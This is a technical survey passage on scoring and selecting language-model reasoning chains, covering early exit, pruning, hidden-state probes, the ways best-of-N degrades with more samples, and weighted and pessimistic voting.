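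Without any labels, the safest choice is a score that needs no training. For mathematics this is usually majority voting. For code, the probability of "yes" is a reasonable substitute, although it needs an extra pass and selects only slightly better than chance. Letting gpt-oss reason before its verdict raised the AUROC of that probability from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of 498 programs, but took about 1,100 more tokens per program. A score can also be stable without being accurate. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of several candidates agree, is untrained and so unaffected by a change of training data, but it was already at chance for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench.

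One can check whether the old scorer still beats the fallback by testing both on labelled problems from the new setting. If the two disagree about as often as the pair of scorers in the earlier AIME example, 150 problems are just enough to distinguish a 6-point gain from zero. If the expected gain is only 2 or 3 points, the check would need many more problems, and the fallback is the better default.

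## Can a chain be judged before it is finished?

Scoring a chain during generation could save far more time than using a final score that takes less compute. A system could use the score to stop a chain once its answer is right (early exit) or to abandon a chain that is going wrong (pruning). Early exit works fairly well right after the generator has written an answer, though a plain token limit often saves as much. The first few hundred tokens show how hard the problem is but little else about how the chain will end. Pruning after about 2,000 tokens looks more promising.

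Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example of what early exit could save. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old the elder will be in 10 years. The right answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers interrupted copies of the chain to ask for an answer at once:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
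|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model spent the second half of its reasoning confirming an answer it already had. This seems to be common. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after settling on its final answer. But the first two answers in the table also agree, and both are wrong. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) warns against treating agreement between successive answers as a safe signal to stop.

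### Scoring the answers inside a chain

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge such intermediate answers:

1. They split the thinking into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. Chunks without an answer joined the nearest chunk that had one.
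3. A small network learned to predict whether the answer was right from the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's final token.

Each training set covered at most 1,000 problems but had between 4,200 and 9,000 labelled chunks, because a chain usually contains several answers. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the best network was a linear probe, with no hidden layer. The AUROC was above 0.7 in most cases and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, though that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

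Early exit also needs good calibration, because it compares each score with a fixed cut-off. If a probe is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. The average gap between the scores and the share of answers that were right was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested early exit with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Stopping at the first answer with a probe score above 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens than full chains and kept the same accuracy, 88.6%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens than full chains and reduced accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. At similar token use, always stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

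These AUROCs are pooled over all problems, and Bulut predicts that they would be substantially lower if tested within each problem. Even a probe that mostly detects easy problems would be useful for early exit, since the generator can safely stop sooner on them. But such a probe can't show which of several answers in the same chain is right. A better baseline would therefore set the number of answers by the problem's difficulty.

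The probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, losing at most 0.04 in AUROC, but less well between mathematics and logic puzzles. On AIME, the calibration gap of probes trained on other datasets rose to between 0.25 and 0.31, so a cut-off of 0.85 is almost meaningless. Transfer also varied between generators. With QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K.

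### Is a token limit enough?

The simplest form of early exit cuts off every chain after the same number of tokens and asks for an answer. Dong and colleagues compared this with two trained rules. They adjusted each rule on calibration questions to lose at most 5% of questions, meaning those that the full chain answers correctly and the shortened chain doesn't. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved with Qwen3-8B.

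| Rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Same token limit for every question | 13.7 | 31.1 |
| Classifier that reads the provisional answers and their probabilities | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 14.1 | 18.9 |

The hidden-state probe saved no more than a token limit on MATH-500 and much less than the limit on MMLU-Pro. The token limit does well on MMLU-Pro partly because the full chain gets 24% of the questions wrong. Cutting those chains short loses no correct answers, and the limit shortens all the long ones.

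For the same reason, correctness isn't quite the right thing to predict for early exit. Dong and colleagues trained their classifier to predict whether stopping would lose a correct answer that the full chain would have reached. Training it on correctness instead reduced its savings on MMLU-Pro from 26.0% to 19.9%. *TERMINATOR* (2026) similarly looks for the point where the chain first reaches the answer it will end with, right or wrong.

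Other evidence favours probes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that exits chosen by a probe kept 98% of full-chain accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens, while exits at a fixed point lost more accuracy on every unfamiliar dataset. The probe that Dong and colleagues tested may have been weak, since its AUROC on MATH-500 was only 0.69. It read hidden states at fixed token counts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' probes read them just after an answer.

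Any exit rule needs rechecking when the questions change. Dong and colleagues calibrated two kinds of rule, token limits and trained classifiers, on one benchmark and tested them on another. Each kind exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, a classifier calibrated on GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500, where chains are about three times as long. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed the problem. Certifying a rule this way with 95% confidence takes at least 59 labelled questions, because a rule that loses 5% of questions has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of losing none of 59.

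### The first 512 tokens

Pruning would save the most computation if bad chains could be identified near their start. Bulut tested this on 89 MATH problems with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and fixed the protocol, including the criterion for success, before the results were known. Bulut computed fifteen summaries of the model's uncertainty and of how its hidden states moved over the first 512 tokens of each chain, then tested whether these improved on the question-only baseline described earlier in predicting the chain's final result.

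On 17 held-out problems, adding the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test detected no effect. Later checks with windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens found none either.

The test is too small to rule out a useful signal, since a gain of 0.167 would be large. It also covers only mathematics and two small models with 4-bit weights. Another way of reading the hidden states might reveal more than the fifteen summaries used here.

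Bulut's rebuild of the four-token probe provides stronger evidence. It used 128 MATH problems, with up to 256 chains each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when chains were pooled across problems, but 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527) within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong chains to compare. The within-problem AUROC stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 from the 32nd token onwards, which suggests that the first few hidden states carried information about the prompt that faded as the model wrote.

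A probe trained to compare chains for the same problem found a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. Much of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of these, the failed chains were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

Both papers can be right because their methods use different parts of the chain to predict different things. Zhang and colleagues' probe judges an answer that the model has just written. Bulut's test uses the opening of a chain to predict how it will end, up to 16,000 tokens later. In the coat problem, a chain that has just reached 48 differs from one that has just reached 50, but both may have begun with "call the original price x".

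Sometimes the opening of a chain doesn't determine whether it will succeed. Bulut took 148 cases in which four attempts from the same starting point had mixed results, and ran four more attempts from each. In 55 of them, three to five of the eight attempts succeeded. A scorer given only such a starting point can't predict which attempts will succeed, however good it is.

Zhang and colleagues' probe was also more accurate later in a chunk. It predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be right with 79% accuracy at the end of a chunk, but only about 69% halfway through and 65% a tenth of the way in. About 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were right, so always guessing "right" may have done as well as the probe over at least the first half of a chunk.

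### Pruning after 2,000 tokens

Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, score chains later and with a larger scorer. Their method, STOP, starts 64 chains and pauses each after 2,048 tokens. It then adds a few special tokens to each chain, and a small trained adapter processes these tokens using the generator's cached intermediate results to produce a score. The generator finishes only the eight highest-scoring chains. To train the scorer, Bi and colleagues sampled up to 32 continuations of each partial chain and labeled the chain with the share that succeeded.

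The table shows the average accuracy of the chains before and after pruning. The generators are three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B.

| Test | Generator | All 64 chains | Eight kept by token confidence | Eight kept by STOP | Tokens saved by STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B | 30.1 | 32.9 | 37.9 | 74% |
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 54.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 72% |
| AIME 2024 | 8B | 76.9 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 80% |
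| AIME 2024 | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 69% |
| GPQA | 1.5B | 33.1 | 35.0 | 48.4 | 67% |
| GPQA | 7B | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.8 | 63% |
| GPQA | 8B | 56.9 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 70% |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.6 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 48% |

STOP raised average accuracy in all 20 combinations of generator and test. It keeps eight chains for every problem, so the gain can't come from recognising which problems are hard. The first 2,048 tokens must therefore contain some information about which chains will succeed, at least for a scorer trained on this task.

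The token savings, however, depend little on the quality of the scores. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains average about 12,200 tokens. Writing 64 openings takes 131,000 tokens and finishing eight of them takes about 81,000 more, compared with 782,000 for 64 full chains. Keeping eight chains at random would also save about 73%. A fairer test gives pruning and ordinary voting the same number of tokens. In that test, STOP raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%, or about two problems out of 30.

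STEP, the method from *Hidden States as Early Signals*, uses a two-layer network to score the hidden state at the end of each paragraph in a chain. The chain's score is the average so far. The server drops a chain only when the chains' caches fill the GPU's memory, and it drops the one with the lowest score. STEP then chooses the answer by a vote over the remaining chains, weighted by their scores.

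With 64 chains per problem, STEP cut the average running time by 45% to 70% compared with majority voting, and improved accuracy by margins ranging from slight to clear. Most of the time saved was on contest problems with long chains. For the two smaller generators, STEP saved only 8% to 22% of the time on science, code and logic questions, where chains are shorter.

Better scores explain little of STEP's speedup. On one contest, voting with DeepSeek-8B took 1,256 seconds of generation plus 1,526 seconds in which chains waited for memory. STEP took 1,024 seconds with no waiting, so about 87% of the time saved came from eliminating the wait. Dropping random chains whenever memory filled up would also have shortened the wait, but the main comparison doesn't include that baseline.

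The gain in accuracy came from the weighted vote. When all 64 chains ran to the end and voted with the same weights, accuracy was up to 2.5 points higher than with pruning in five of six tests and equal in the sixth. Pruning with STEP thus saves a lot of time but loses a little accuracy.

### How often to score

A search that chooses between partial chains also has to decide how often to choose. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, vary this with a setting g. Their search scores a set of partial chains and keeps the best B₁. It extends each of these by g − 1 steps without scoring, then writes B₂ alternative versions of the next step and scores again. With g = 1 this is ordinary beam search. The total compute is approximately

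$$2B_1\frac{L}{g}\left[\,T(g-1+B_2)P_g+\alpha B_2P_v\,\right]$$

where L is the number of steps in a solution, T is the number of tokens per step, P_g and P_v are the parameter counts of the generator and verifier, and α is a constant that depends on the verifier.

The second term is almost zero for a probe, but scoring less often still saves compute because the generator produces fewer alternatives. With B₂ = 4, it generates four steps for every step of a finished chain when g = 1, but only two when g = 3.

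Chen and colleagues used reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as verifiers. Scoring at every step was often wasteful, because in more than half of the cases a score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. The best scoring frequency depended on the generator. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's peak accuracy was about 4 points higher when it was scored every third step than when it was scored every step, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best when scored every step. Harder MATH problems needed more frequent scoring, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent scoring tended to do better when there was enough compute.

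The paper reports gains of 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, with over 52% less compute, but the 3.6-point gain comes from choosing g on the test problems. When the researchers chose g on separate problems, their search reached 90.1% with 64 generations and about half the compute, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N.

### Where did the chain go wrong?

If a scorer could find the step that ruined a chain, the generator could go back and continue from just before it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled continuations from many points in each wrong chain to estimate V_t, the chance of still reaching the right answer after step t. The best chance from that point on is

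$$V^*_t=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}$$

The fatal step is the first one at which V* is 0.1 or less. If the chances after steps 0 to 4 are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0, then V* is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so step 3 is fatal. The drop at step 1 doesn't count because the chance rises to 0.5 after step 2. This differs from ReProbe's target, because a step can be incorrect without being fatal.

The researchers then trained a probe on final answers and counted how often it gave a wrong chain a score of 0.5 or more:

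| Kind of failure | Meaning | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | V* is at most 0.1 from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | V* falls to 0.1 or less partway through | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | V* stays above 0.1 throughout | 49% | 47% |

The probe was thus worst at detecting the chains that had become hopeless. Perhaps the model is often confident in a wrong answer by the end of these chains, but still uncertain at the end of near misses. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of continuations, scored near misses higher than chains with a fatal step, reversing the first probe's order. The hidden states therefore contain information about the kind of failure, but the probe trained on final-answer labels didn't use it well.

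No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the chain's length. Fatal steps tend to come late, about 70% to 75% of the way through, and the rule always selects a late step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rule was within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained on the fatal steps themselves reached 46.3% and was less accurate than the rule in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training setups.

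These results don't prove that the information is missing. The labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, and for about half of the chains, the software mistakenly read the hidden state from an earlier step instead of the final one.

Sampling continuations located the fatal step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases, though the test used the same continuations that had defined the fatal steps. The method sampled from 6.6 points per chain, with at least four continuations at each point and up to 4,096 tokens per continuation. Locating one mistake could therefore take over 100,000 tokens, enough to write at least six new chains at the 16,000-token limit.

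## How should the scores be used as more answers are sampled?

Sampling more chains makes it more likely that at least one is right, but also that a wrong one gets a very high score. The accuracy of best-of-N can therefore level off or fall as N grows. Combining the scores with a vote is usually safer. The scores can also help identify which problems need more samples or a check that uses more compute.

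### A ceiling that more samples can't raise

The simplest scorer accepts or rejects each chain. Suppose that the generator solves a problem with probability p, and that the scorer accepts a correct chain with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A new chain is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the system returns one of the accepted chains at random, the chance that it is correct is

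$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 0.56. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more chains only makes it likelier that the scorer accepts at least one:

| Samples | At least one correct (pass@N) | At least one accepted | Returned chain is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 73% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 93% | 52% |
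| 8 | 94% | 99% | 56% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 100% | 56% |

After eight samples, the system's success rate barely improves, although pass@N is still rising. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, under this selection rule, wrong acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N times the average false-acceptance rate f. If f is 1%, the loss with five samples is at most 5 percentage points, so with few samples the system works almost as well as it would with a scorer that never accepted a wrong chain.

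The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds, which are the generator's own odds multiplied by t/f:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

In the example, raising t from 0.9 to 1 raises the ceiling only from 56% to 59%, while cutting f from 0.3 to 0.1 instead raises it to 79%. When there are many candidates, rejecting wrong chains matters much more than accepting every correct one.

The ceiling is also lower for harder problems. With p = 0.05 and the same scorer, it is 14%. If the generator can't solve a problem at all, every accepted chain is wrong, and more samples make the system more likely to return a wrong answer instead of no answer. In the example, the chance of a wrong answer rises from 30% with one sample to 97% with ten. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this for programs checked by incomplete unit tests, and treats returning a wrong program that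 passes the tests as a loss. With the rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the best number of samples was at most three, even without counting the computation used.

### Why the highest score can get worse

An accept-or-reject scorer levels off, but choosing the highest of many graded scores can get steadily worse. Suppose that 30% of a generator's chains for a problem are correct and score 0.8, 65% are wrong and score 0.4, and the remaining 5% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-N is right only if the sample contains a correct chain and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

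$$0.95^N-0.65^N$$

The chance that the highest-scored chain is correct rises from 30% with one sample to 66% with six, then falls to 44% with 16 and 4% with 64. The scorer's within-problem AUROC is still 0.93, because it overrates only one wrong chain in 14.

Guo and colleagues, who built SWIFT, report a real case of this. All the scorers in the table selected from Llama-3.2-3B's answers to GSM8K problems, and a single answer was correct 53.0% of the time.

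| Scorer | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| RLHFlow-8B | 52.4 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| Skywork-8B | 77.2 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| SWIFT | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

With 64 candidates, Math-Shepherd was almost 10 points worse than no selection. Other scorers improved on the same candidates, so the candidates weren't the cause. The problems were also familiar, since Math-Shepherd's developers had trained it on GSM8K and MATH. But the result depended on the generator. On GSM8K chains from Ministral-8B, Math-Shepherd rose from 84.8% with four candidates to 86.8% with 64, so it may have scored certain faults in the smaller Llama's chains too highly. Other pairings failed in the same way. On the algebra questions of AQuA-RAT, Eurus-7B fell from 48.4% to 27.2% with Ministral's chains, while a single answer was right 56.6% of the time.

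*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a scorer can have a small average error and still fail like this. Let ε be its root-mean-square error over the generator's chains. In the worst case, the expected quality of best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy's by at least

$$(1-e^{-3})\sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{32}}$$

so the loss can grow with the square root of N. The reason is that a small average error can consist of large errors on a few chains. If ε is 0.1, for example, the scorer could be exactly right about 15 chains in 16 and overrate the other by 0.4. A sample of 48 chains contains at least one of the overrated chains 95% of the time. The guarantee in an earlier section, that best-of-N loses at most 2ε, holds for any N only because it assumes that *every* score is within ε of the truth.

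This is a worst case, and a scorer whose errors are spread more evenly may never show it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes rejection sampling, a remedy from the same line of theory. Instead of always taking the top-scoring chain, it accepts chains at random, with a higher probability for those with higher scores.

### How the cheap scorers scale

SWIFT mostly avoids the decline, at least up to 64 candidates from the generator it was trained on. Its average accuracy over five datasets and three generators rose from 69.8% with four candidates to 75.9% with 16, but only to 77.4% with 64. In two of the 15 dataset-generator combinations, accuracy fell by a point at one of these steps, which is within the noise for 500 problems.

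Other small scorers did less well, as LiLaVe's results showed. Montgomery and colleagues tested their text scorer on AIME with 2 to 128 candidates. Best-of-N accuracy soon levelled off and then declined, and it was far below voting at large N for generators of every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But TrajSelector kept its lead over voting with up to 64 candidates.

Combining two scorers that make different mistakes can guard against overrated chains, because a wrong chain then needs a high score from both to be chosen. Guo and colleagues rescaled the scores from SWIFT and a larger reward model to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. Accuracy improved on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, particularly with many candidates, but hardly changed on MATH, where the larger reward models were much weaker than SWIFT. Running the larger model gives up most of SWIFT's savings in compute, but a second small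 scorer could be used in the same way.

### Weighting a vote by the scores

A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the chains that give the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so a single overrated chain has little influence. In the example with the overrated chains, suppose the ordinary wrong chains split evenly between two answers. With enough samples, plain voting returns one of those wrong answers, because each gets 32.5% of the votes and the correct answer gets only 30%. Best-of-N returns an overrated chain. The weighted vote returns the correct answer, whose weight is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per sample, compared with 0.13 for each common wrong answer and 0.05 for the overrated one.

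Weighting doesn't always help. For the eight candidates in the coat problem, where the right answer is 50 euros, the totals are:

| Answer | Votes | Total score | Average score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| 46.08 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.30 |

The weighted vote returns 48, which is wrong, because four mediocre scores add up to more than two good ones. The last column uses a different rule, pessimistic verification, which averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty for answers with few votes:

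$$\text{average score}-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n+1}$$

Here n is the number of chains that give the answer, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5, the value Montgomery and colleagues use, the rule returns 50. It would still return 50 if candidate 5, which is wrong, had scored 0.90, the highest score of any chain. With α = 0, the rule compares plain averages, which worked very badly with self-certainty. With a very large α, the rule becomes majority voting.

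The weighted vote and the pessimistic rule depend on the scale of the scores, while best-of-N depends only on their order. In the coat problem, squaring the scores changes the weighted vote's answer from 48 to 50, and raising α above 0.83 changes the pessimistic rule's answer from 50 to 48. So it makes sense to tune the score scaling and α on labelled problems.

In the 32-candidate test by Montgomery and colleagues, weighted voting beat plain voting by about 2 points on AIME, 0.5 on LiveBench Math and 1.5 on GPQA. The pessimistic rule beat it by 2.1 and 2.5 points on the two AIME sets, 0.8 on LiveBench Math and 2.1 on GPQA. These gains are small, but neither rule lost to plain voting on any of the four sets, whereas best-of-N lost on three.

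The gain was largest with few candidates. With four per problem on AIME 2024, the two rules reached 79.7%, 3.7 points above plain voting. Small votes often end in a tie, and even a mediocre score breaks ties better than random choice.

### The same budget spent on a reasoning verifier

Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, writes a long critique of each candidate before giving a verdict. Montgomery and colleagues compared it with their small scorer on AIME 2025, using pessimistic voting with both. The budget included generation and verification.

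Checking 32 candidates once with Heimdall takes about one and a half times as much computation as writing them, while the small scorer adds 2%. With a budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, enough for about eight candidates and the small scorer, the small scorer's hybrid voting was 6.1 points more accurate than Heimdall. With twice that budget, the difference was 2.5 points. Heimdall did best when it checked each candidate twice. With two checks, it matched hybrid voting at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, enough for roughly 35 candidates with the small scorer, and was more accurate with larger budgets.

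The paper's headline figure is a 15.3-point lead for the small scorer's vote over Heimdall at equal running time. The lead is less impressive because it was measured at 13.8 minutes, which, according to the paper's timings, is just long enough for the generator to write one candidate and Heimdall to check it twice. Heimdall therefore had nothing to choose between, while the small scorer's vote could use about 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall could check four candidates, and the lead was only 2.8 points. The lead disappeared at 22.5 minutes, when Heimdall had about seven candidates and the small scorer about 30.

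Heimdall is therefore much better at judging a candidate, but when compute is limited, sampling more candidates helps more than judging them better. Heimdall becomes worth the extra compute once additional votes stop changing the result. These timings are for a single GPU, which generates four chains in only slightly more time than one, so the crossover would come at a different point on a busy server.

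### Sampling more only when the score is low

A system doesn't need to sample the same number of chains for every problem. In conditional majority voting, Piotrowski and colleagues generate one chain and score it with LiLaVe. If the score is above a threshold, they return that answer. Otherwise, they generate n more chains and take a vote. If the first score is too low on a share q of problems, the average number of chains is

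$$1+qn$$

With 16 extra chains for 30% of problems, that is 5.8 chains per problem instead of 16.

This rule compares scores for different problems, so it can work even if the scorer recognises only how difficult a problem is. On linear equations and GSM-Symbolic, conditional voting was more accurate than ordinary voting over a wide range of lower budgets. The best threshold varied with the budget, so it needs tuning on separate problems. In early experiments, later answers also tended to disagree more when the first score was lower, which suggests drawing more samples when the score is lower.

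The same threshold can decide when to ask a model to correct its own answer. When Piotrowski and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to correct every answer, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking only when the LiLaVe score was low improved accuracy clearly on two of four datasets and slightly on the others. The best thresholds ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, and the researchers appear to have chosen them using the test questions, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

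### Guiding the chains and then voting

A weighted vote can't help if none of the chains reaches the right answer. Beam search can, by scoring steps as the generator writes them, but it may keep five versions of the same mistake. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine the two approaches. Their method, VGSC, builds each chain one step at a time:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
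2. One verifier estimates V, the chance that the step is correct. Another estimates Q, the chance that a chain continuing from there will reach the right answer.
3. The system accepts the step with probability (VQ)^α, where a larger α makes it stricter. After a rejection, the generator proposes another step, up to five in all.
4. If the system rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.

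The system writes five chains separately in this way and takes an unweighted vote. Because the chains are never ranked against one another, a single overrated step can't end up in all five, as it can in beam search.

Q is included because a correct step may make no progress toward a solution. In one example, beam search guided only by step correctness kept writing out further terms of a sequence. Every step was correct and scored close to 1, but the search never started on the proof.

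The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator and two 7-billion-parameter verifiers on five sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MATH | Trillion operations per MATH problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 47.9 | 70.6 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2 | 76.5 | 45 |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 59.4 | 80.5 | 253 |
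| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0 | 77.4 | 339 |
| Beam search on Q, then a vote | 60.7 | 79.0 | 217 |
| VGSC with α = 10 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 290 |

Beam search guided by step-correctness scores did worse on average than a single chain, although it did well on MATH, where the verifiers' training problems came from. On olympiad and science questions, widening the beam eventually lowered accuracy, which is the same problem that best-of-N has, repeated at every step.

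VGSC's lead over the weighted vote is smaller than it appears in the table. The weighted vote averaged 61.1%, 2 points behind VGSC, when it scored each chain by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores. Also, α = 10 was the best of four values on the test questions, and VGSC averaged 59.5% with α = 1.

This version also takes a lot of compute, most of it for the large verifiers. The same compute would be enough for a plain vote among about 160 chains. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried VGSC with ReProbe, which reads hidden states and would remove most of that compute. They report gains in average accuracy with both kinds of verifier, but guidance from ReProbe was less useful on common-sense questions.

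VGSC can also do worse than a plain vote if the verifier is wrong about a whole type of question. One question asked whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, since it falls between them in the alphabet. Two of three sampled chains gave the right answer, but their scores were 0.001 and 0.074, while a chain that looked for a connection in meaning scored 0.416. The plain vote was right, and the weighted vote and VGSC were both wrong. (The two chains with the right answer had also reasoned badly, so the vote was lucky.)

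### When a more expensive check pays

The ceiling formula makes it simple to compare checks that need different amounts of compute. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared reward models across 14 fields, measured t and f for several checks on answers to MATH-500. One check is to solve the problem again and compare the answers. In another, called a "backward probe", one model writes reasoning that leads to the proposed answer, and a second model tries to recover the answer from that reasoning. The last column applies the measured rates to the earlier example, where the generator is right 30% of the time.

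| Check | Accepts correct answers (t) | Accepts wrong answers (f) | Tokens written | Ceiling at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve again, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 | 79% |
| Backward probe, 8B | 70.1% | 10.8% | 1,034 | 74% |
| Backward probe, 1.7B | 63.9% | 12.5% | 1,034 | 69% |
| Average token log-probability | 61.9% | 30.3% | 0 | 47% |
| Generator's probability of "yes" | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 | 36% |

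The free checks are much weaker, mainly because they accept many wrong answers. The backward probe works almost as well as solving the problem again and uses a fifth of the tokens. These rates come from generators that were right about 96% of the time, so they may differ on harder problems.

Running the same check twice helps less than the formula implies, because repeated checks of one candidate are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes. For example, a model that answered 48 to the coat problem once is likely to do so again. If two re-solves did make independent errors, requiring both to agree would raise the ceiling from 79% to 97%.

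Lee and colleagues built these checks into PriceCheck, a system that decides whether to give an answer or decline. It can start with a check that takes little compute, settle the clear cases and send the rest to one that takes more. With a target that at most 1.5% of the answers it gave would be wrong, PriceCheck answered 76.1% of the time and met the target in all 15 test splits. Without any checks, 4.3% of the answers were wrong. Under the same rules, a prompted judge could answer at most 71.9% of the time and a trained PRM at most 66.6%.

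PriceCheck answered most often when it relied on repeated solving by the 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers instead asked for the acceptable rule that used the least compute on answers from an unfamiliar generator, the selected rule often started with a small model. PriceCheck then answered 77.7% of the time instead of 79.8%, but used less than a third as many tokens, weighted by model size. However, starting with a small model reduced estimated GPU time by only about 30%.

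A scorer that uses little compute could filter candidates in a similar way. A correct chain is much more likely to be somewhere in the top five than in first place. In the example with the overrated chains, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is correct 44% of the time, but the top five include a correct one more than 99% of the time. With 64 candidates, the figures are 4% and 78%. Checking five chains with a reliable but compute-intensive method would therefore recover most of what best-of-N loses. If the task has a final answer, the check only needs to compare the distinct answers. In the coat problem, the only answers with more than one vote are 48 and 50.

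### Tasks with no answer to vote on

When a task ends in a repaired program or a changed set of files, the system can't choose an answer by vote, so it needs a judge unless it has good tests.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model to compare two runs and score each from 1 to 20. Each run's final score is the average of all 20 possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, rather than the single most likely score. If the model gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, the run scores 15.4. This removes ties, which occurred in 27% of comparisons when a judge gave single scores. In one pair of runs, a judge using a five-point scale preferred the right run 12 times in 100 and tied the other 88 times, so breaking the ties by coin toss would give 56 correct choices on average. Averaging over 20 levels gave 77 correct choices.

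On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, using the judge to choose among five runs by GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. On the software issues of SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, with a ceiling of 84.4%. The judge therefore achieved about 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench V2 and 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

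These gains required many calls to the judge. Kwok and colleagues scored each pair eight times on each of three criteria, so comparing all ten pairs among five runs would take 240 evaluations. For larger pools, they first compare each run with two others, then every run with a few leaders. With 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. If a scorer that needs little compute first reduced the 20 runs to five, the judge would need only ten comparisons, but the paper doesn't test this.

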